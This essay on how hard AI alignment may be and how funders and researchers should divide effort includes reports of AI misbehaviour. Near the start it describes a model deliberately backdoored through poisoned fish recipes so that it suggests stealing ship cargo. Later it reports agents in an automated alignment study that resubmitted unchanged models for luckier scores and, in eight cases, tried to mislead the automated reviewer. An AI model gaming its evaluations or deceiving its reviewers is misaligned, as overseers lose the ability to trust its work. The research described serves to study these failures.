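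A misaligned model can pass an alignment test without trying to deceive anyone. Owain Evans, an alignment researcher, described an example in an interview with Qureshi (2026). His team trained a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish, when they also included something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry. The bad training had affected its general character, but only on subjects connected with the sea. Diluting the bad data with good data, or retraining the model on good examples, made it look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the bad behaviour often returned in contexts that resembled the bad data.

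The experimenters planted that fault on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. But a model that learned to cheat in scored tasks and behaved well everywhere else would show the same pattern as in the fish example. Evans regards today's helpful chatbots as a success for existing methods, but he thinks those methods are not nearly reliable enough for systems that will make much more important decisions.

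### Evidence that could tell the two apart

The warning applies to tests that wait for misbehaviour. Other research looks for results that should already differ between easy and hard worlds, before very powerful systems exist. For example, researchers can use realistic training to try to produce a small version of a failure that pessimists predict, such as a model that fakes good behaviour to protect its aims. If the failure appears readily, alignment is probably hard. If many teams try and fail to produce it, that is evidence for an easy world, because pessimists expected them to succeed.

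Finding out how hard alignment is might be much easier than solving it, so some researchers have argued that it should come before most attempts at a solution. They measure difficulty as a ratio: how long it would take to build artificial general intelligence if nobody did so until they were 95% confident it was safe, divided by how long it will take at the present pace. If it would take ten years at the present pace, a ratio of 1.2 means two extra years, which developers might agree to. A ratio of 2 means ten extra years, which would need government involvement. One critic objects that progress on easy problems, such as getting chatbots to be polite, may give no evidence about the hard ones.

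Looking inside models could also help. Qureshi's interview covers activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's hidden states in plain language. They have recovered information that a model was concealing, but their descriptions are sometimes false. Evans thinks they might detect when a hidden trigger has set off bad behaviour, but is less hopeful that they could find a trigger that hasn't been activated yet. They would therefore be better at detecting misaligned behaviour as it happens than at showing that a model is aligned.

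Most of these methods could show that alignment is hard more quickly than they could show that it is easy. One convincing example can show that a dangerous failure is real, but showing that there is none takes many failed attempts to find it by people who were trying hard. If alignment is easy, confidence will therefore grow slowly, and developers will keep taking precautions in the meantime. Research that makes those precautions less burdensome, such as probes that replace an expensive monitor or sandboxes that let training continue safely, would help developers sooner than research meant to prove that the precautions are unnecessary.

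## What else the same people and money could do

Cheaper monitors and better sandboxes would help developers even if alignment is easy, but building them has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of the same staff and money. If alignment is easy, the worst remaining dangers come from what people do with AI, and work aimed directly at those dangers may do more good than alignment research that happens to help with them.

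Suppose a new probe would lower the chance of an engineered pandemic by 0.01 percentage points, and the same money spent on protective equipment would lower it by 0.05. A donor who was sure that alignment is easy should buy the equipment, even though the probe would also help. A donor who is unsure also has to count what the probe would do if alignment is hard, and compare its total benefit with that of more specialised projects.

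### What would be left to work on

One alignment researcher who argued in late 2025 that intent alignment was already happening listed what he would work on instead. His list included ending factory farming, protecting digital minds (AI systems that might be able to suffer), defending against bioterrorism, preventing anyone from gaining permanent absolute power, and keeping economic competition from destroying what people value. He left out poverty and disease. If power is widely shared after advanced AI arrives, he expects economic growth to solve both, and if it isn't, he thinks the poor and the sick will do badly anyway. He would still do the obvious alignment work and watch for signs of trouble.

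Aligned AI would probably solve some of these problems without much deliberate effort, but not others. Companies train their systems on tasks that customers pay for, partly because it is much easier to collect feedback on a poem than on whether a society is just. An intent-aligned system does what its users ask, so it would help a farmer keep more chickens in less space as well as help a drug company find a cure. Animals and digital minds have no money and give no instructions. Intent alignment also wouldn't prevent a coup by the people instructing the AI. Nearly everyone wants protection from pandemics, but attackers can use AI too, so the outcome depends on whether AI helps attack or defence more.

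Forethought, the research organisation behind the 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, works on several problems that would remain after alignment is solved. It is also interested in secret loyalties, where the work overlaps with alignment research because a method for finding a model's concealed aims would be useful for both alignment and coup prevention.

Some years ago, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley argued more generally that alignment was not the most valuable use of additional effort. He thought that research on learning people's preferences, or on making systems behave well in unfamiliar situations, did little for humanity's survival, and that new researchers who could think deeply should mostly work on something else. He complained that people took him to mean nobody should work on alignment.

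His main critic replied that he had left out the biggest benefit. If alignment is easier, more developers will align their systems, and those who don't will gain less of an advantage over those who do. This is a good reply if alignment is hard. If ordinary training already aligns systems, careless developers gain little by skipping the extra work, so making alignment even easier achieves less. The case for working on something else is therefore strongest if alignment is easy.

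### The size of the field

By a count from September 2025, about 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 490 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 100. Around 120 of the technical staff belonged to groups that mainly study interpretability. The true numbers are higher, because the count leaves out people who do safety research at organisations without a safety label and undercounts some of the organisations it includes. One research centre was listed with 10 technical staff, but someone there said it had about 18.

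Funding has grown much faster than the 21% a year at which the same count found technical staff growing. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
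| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025. The true total is smaller because some funders give through others, and part of it is still only planned. For example, Manifund expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its grants for making society more resilient to AI. The figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

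Some of this money already goes to the alternatives. The OpenAI Foundation's plans include defences against biological and cyber attacks. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that plans to give up to $100 million this year, works on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, as well as animal welfare. A new German fund lists power concentration among its interests. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has had a private fund for digital minds, but Manifund found no working page for it. Manifund doesn't break down the totals by problem, so its figures don't show how neglected each alternative is.

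People seem to be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, and that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A recruiter has a reason to stress the shortage, but the claim is believable given Manifund's estimate that the equivalent of 75 full-time staff handle Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, or about $13 million each.

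If money is plentiful, funding one more interpretability project may not reduce funding for biodefence, but the researcher who takes the job gives up every other job. Hedged research therefore competes with other work mostly for the time of the people who do it and of those who decide whether to fund it. Money is still limited, since Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down good proposals in favour of its most important bets.

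### Two specialists and a hedge

Hedged research can be worth something whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard and still be a poor choice. The following example compares three projects that cost the same, using illustrative payoffs.

| Project | Payoff if alignment is easy | Payoff if alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Research only useful if ordinary training fails | 0 | 12 |
| Work on another problem, such as preventing coups | 6 | 2 |
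| Hedged research | 1 | 10 |

The hedged project is never the best choice, whatever the chance of an easy world. A funder could instead spend five sixths of the budget on the hard-world research and one sixth on preventing coups. In an easy world this yields one sixth of 6, or 1. In a hard world it yields five sixths of 12 plus one sixth of 2, or about 10.3. This mixture does as well as the hedged project if alignment is easy and better if it is hard.

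A slightly larger easy-world payoff changes this. Any mixture of the two specialised projects that pays *e* in an easy world pays

12 − (5/3)*e*

in a hard one. This equals 10 when *e* is 1.2. If the hedged project pays more than 1.2 in an easy world, no mixture of the other two can match it in both worlds at once.

The hedged project may still not have the highest expected value. If it is worth 3 in an easy world, it beats the hard-world research when the chance of an easy world is above 40%, and it beats preventing coups when that chance is below about 73%. Between those figures, it is the best single choice. The table shows the expected values at three probabilities.

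| Chance that alignment is easy | Hard-world research | Preventing coups | Hedged, easy payoff 1 | Hedged, easy payoff 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.4 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

The case for hedged research can depend on whether its benefit if alignment is easy is closer to 1 or 3, and estimates of that benefit are rarely precise enough to tell. If the benefit is a more reliable product, and there is a two-thirds chance that a company would have paid for the same improvement anyway, an apparent benefit of 3 shrinks to an expected benefit of 1.

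### When each grant is worth less than the last

The example assumes that ten grants for the same kind of work achieve ten times as much as one. In practice, funders support the best ideas and people first, so later grants achieve less.

Diminishing returns can make the hedged project worth funding even when it is worth only 1 in an easy world. Suppose the chance of an easy world is 50%, so that the first grant to hard-world research is worth 6, the first to hedged research 5.5 and the first to preventing coups 4. Suppose each further grant for the same kind of work is worth 20% less than the one before. A funder with six grants should put three into hard-world research, two into hedged research and one into preventing coups, for a total of about 28.5. Without the hedged option, the best possible total is about 24.9. This gain assumes that the hedged work has its own supply of good ideas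 and people. If it competes with hard-world research for the same few experts, the gain is smaller.

Diminishing returns are also a reason to fund whatever other funders have neglected. A common assumption is that each doubling of a field's effort achieves about the same amount, so an extra dollar achieves half as much in a field twice the size. In 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving committed more than five times as much to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding as to biosecurity. If other funders followed the same pattern, an extra dollar would do more good in AI safety only if a doubling there achieved more than five times as much as a doubling in biosecurity. That is reasonable to believe if alignment is probably hard but difficult to believe if it is easy, although much of the AI money pays for security, which is useful either way.

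Some people propose dividing the field's work in proportion to the probabilities, so that someone who thinks there is a 75% chance of an easy world would want 75% of the work to suit that case. The rule follows from the assumption about doublings, provided that a doubling is worth the same in both worlds. Let *x* be the share of work aimed at an easy world and *p* the chance of one. The expected value is then

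*p* log *x* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *x*)

which is highest when *x* equals *p*. The rule is about the whole field, not any one person. If the field already does too little of one kind of work, a newcomer should do that kind full-time.

### Research that aligned AI could do itself

If alignment is easy, future AI systems will be able and willing to do what researchers ask, including much of the remaining safety research. Then the only benefit of doing a piece of research now is having the results sooner.

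Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much of this research current models can do. Working at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, they chose ten known failures, including deception, invented claims, agreeing with a user's mistakes, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix it in a small open-weight model. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate evaluator scored the model, and the agents shared their results and tried again for up to 48 hours.

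The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the training closes:

*c* = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that was honest in 40% of tests and is now honest in 70% has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results:

(*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₖ)^(1/*k*)

A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on the three benchmarks scores about 43% overall. One that closes 80% and 70% on two benchmarks but nothing on the third scores zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving on only one benchmark. The rules also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, and barred the agents from training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's behaviour.

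Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly did well when an automated auditor tested the models in conversations of one to five turns.

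For comparison, the team paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each in model use, cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unfair. The agents tried about 150 methods and could learn from each result, while the researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it. Picking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates success. If all 150 methods truly closed 50% of the gap, and the measurements had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would appear to close about 58%. Another comparison avoids most of these problems. The team gave 30 new runs a researcher's idea to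 start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so for well-defined problems like these, the team detected no difference from an experienced person's guidance.

The agents' supervisors could also be wrong about what they were rewarding. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its plans. The team did not report any method produced by these attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a future agent might.

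In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap on automated audits, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the experiment measured only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix, so it doesn't show that Sonnet could replace all of that training.

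### What people would still have to supply

People chose the ten failures and had benchmarks for all of them. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so the quality of the result depended on having several good benchmarks. Automated researchers can't fix a failure that nobody has noticed or learned to measure. If alignment is easy, a person who wants to be useful might therefore do better to look for new failures and build tests for them than to compete with agents at fixing known ones.

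In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI doubt that automation will work so well on the rest of alignment research. They worry about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear measure of success and which people tend to judge wrongly. One example is deciding what a set of test results implies about a much more capable model. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that judges miss. Agents may make these mistakes even if they are not trying to deceive anyone.

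Combining evidence is another such task. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about 0.03%. If they all rest on the same assumption and are wrong only when it is false, the chance is 20%. Copies of one model share their training and may share their blind spots, so a thousand automated studies run by those copies could provide much less evidence than they seem to. In most sciences, later experience would expose the error. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment, people may discover it only after deploying a dangerous system.

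This objection matters far more if alignment is hard. If alignment is easy, a flawed study that concludes a new model is safe is usually right anyway, because ordinary training has made the model safe. Automated research may therefore provide much of the value that hedged research has in an easy world, while humans would still be needed to provide its value in a hard one. In the portfolio example, that would lower the easy-world payoff towards 1.

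At least one large funder still expects people to be needed. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, now leads Resolution.

AI could also do much of the research for the alternatives, such as designing vaccines or meat substitutes. But a vaccine still needs trials and factories, and a law against secret control of government AI still has to pass parliament. These steps take time however good AI is at research, and the law may be impossible to pass once someone has seized power. The prospect of AI labour is therefore a weaker reason to delay these alternatives than to delay research that a company could hand to its agents next year.

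### Who could switch

Money is easy to move between problems, but skills often aren't. Someone who has spent five years on interpretability, studying the insides of language models, may be excellent at that and mediocre at campaigning against factory farms. Suppose that if alignment is easy, she would do 3 units of good by staying in interpretability, while a typical specialist in farm animal welfare does 6. If she would be only a third as effective as the specialist, she would do 2 by switching, so she should stay. A donor choosing between the two fields should still compare 3 with 6.

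Researchers lose less by switching to neighbouring work. Someone who trains activation probes could apply much of what she knows to screening requests for help with pathogens, or to checking that a company has deployed the model its auditors examined. Students also lose less by switching, because they have less specialised knowledge that would go unused.

Funders evidently believe that people can switch fields. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, offers up to $200,000 to people who move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, according to Manifund. Coefficient Giving has committed an initial $10 million to an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to take up AI safety. Most of this effort brings people into the field. Hedged research uses the time of experienced alignment researchers, and there is less evidence about how well they do when they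 leave for other work.

### If far more is at stake when alignment is hard

Supporters of alignment research can answer all of this by pointing to the stakes. If alignment is hard and the research fails, humanity could lose everything permanently. Reducing invented citations or using medical AI a year earlier is trivial by comparison. If a project is worth 1 unit in an easy world and 1,000 in a hard one, its expected value is about 11 units even for someone 99% sure that alignment is easy. Only about one of those units comes from the easy world. On this view, the project is well worth doing, and its payoff in an easy world is almost irrelevant.

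The rule for dividing the field's work changes accordingly. If a doubling of effort is worth *S* times as much in a hard world as in an easy one, the best share for easy-world problems is

*x* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*S*)

With a 75% chance of an easy world, this share is 75% when *S* is 1, about 23% when *S* is 10, and about 3% when *S* is 100.

*S* also depends on how much the work can change what happens, so high stakes alone don't make it large. If alignment is so hard that research will almost certainly fail, another year of it achieves little, however terrible the outcome. Some people go further and act as if alignment is easy, because they think nothing can save us otherwise. Others reply that this is wishful thinking for anyone who still has a workable plan for the hard case.

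The worst human abuses of AI could also be as bad, or nearly as bad, as losing control of it. A dictator whose police and army never disobey might stay in power indefinitely, and an engineered pandemic could kill billions. Suppose AI systems have a 20% chance of taking over if alignment is hard, and people have a 4% chance of using AI to seize permanent power if alignment is easy. If the two outcomes are equally bad, and doubling the effort on either risk reduces it by the same fraction, *S* is 5. With a 75% chance that alignment is easy, the best share for easy-world problems is then 37.5% rather than 3%. Preventing human takeovers would also be useful if alignment is hard, which would raise that share.

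This reply strengthens the case for hedged research that addresses the extreme risks that would remain if alignment is easy, such as methods that find secret loyalties or stop a model from helping with a biological weapon. It doesn't strengthen the case for research whose payoff in that case is a more reliable product or faster adoption. Someone who takes extreme risks as seriously as the argument from stakes requires should give those ordinary benefits almost no weight when choosing between projects.
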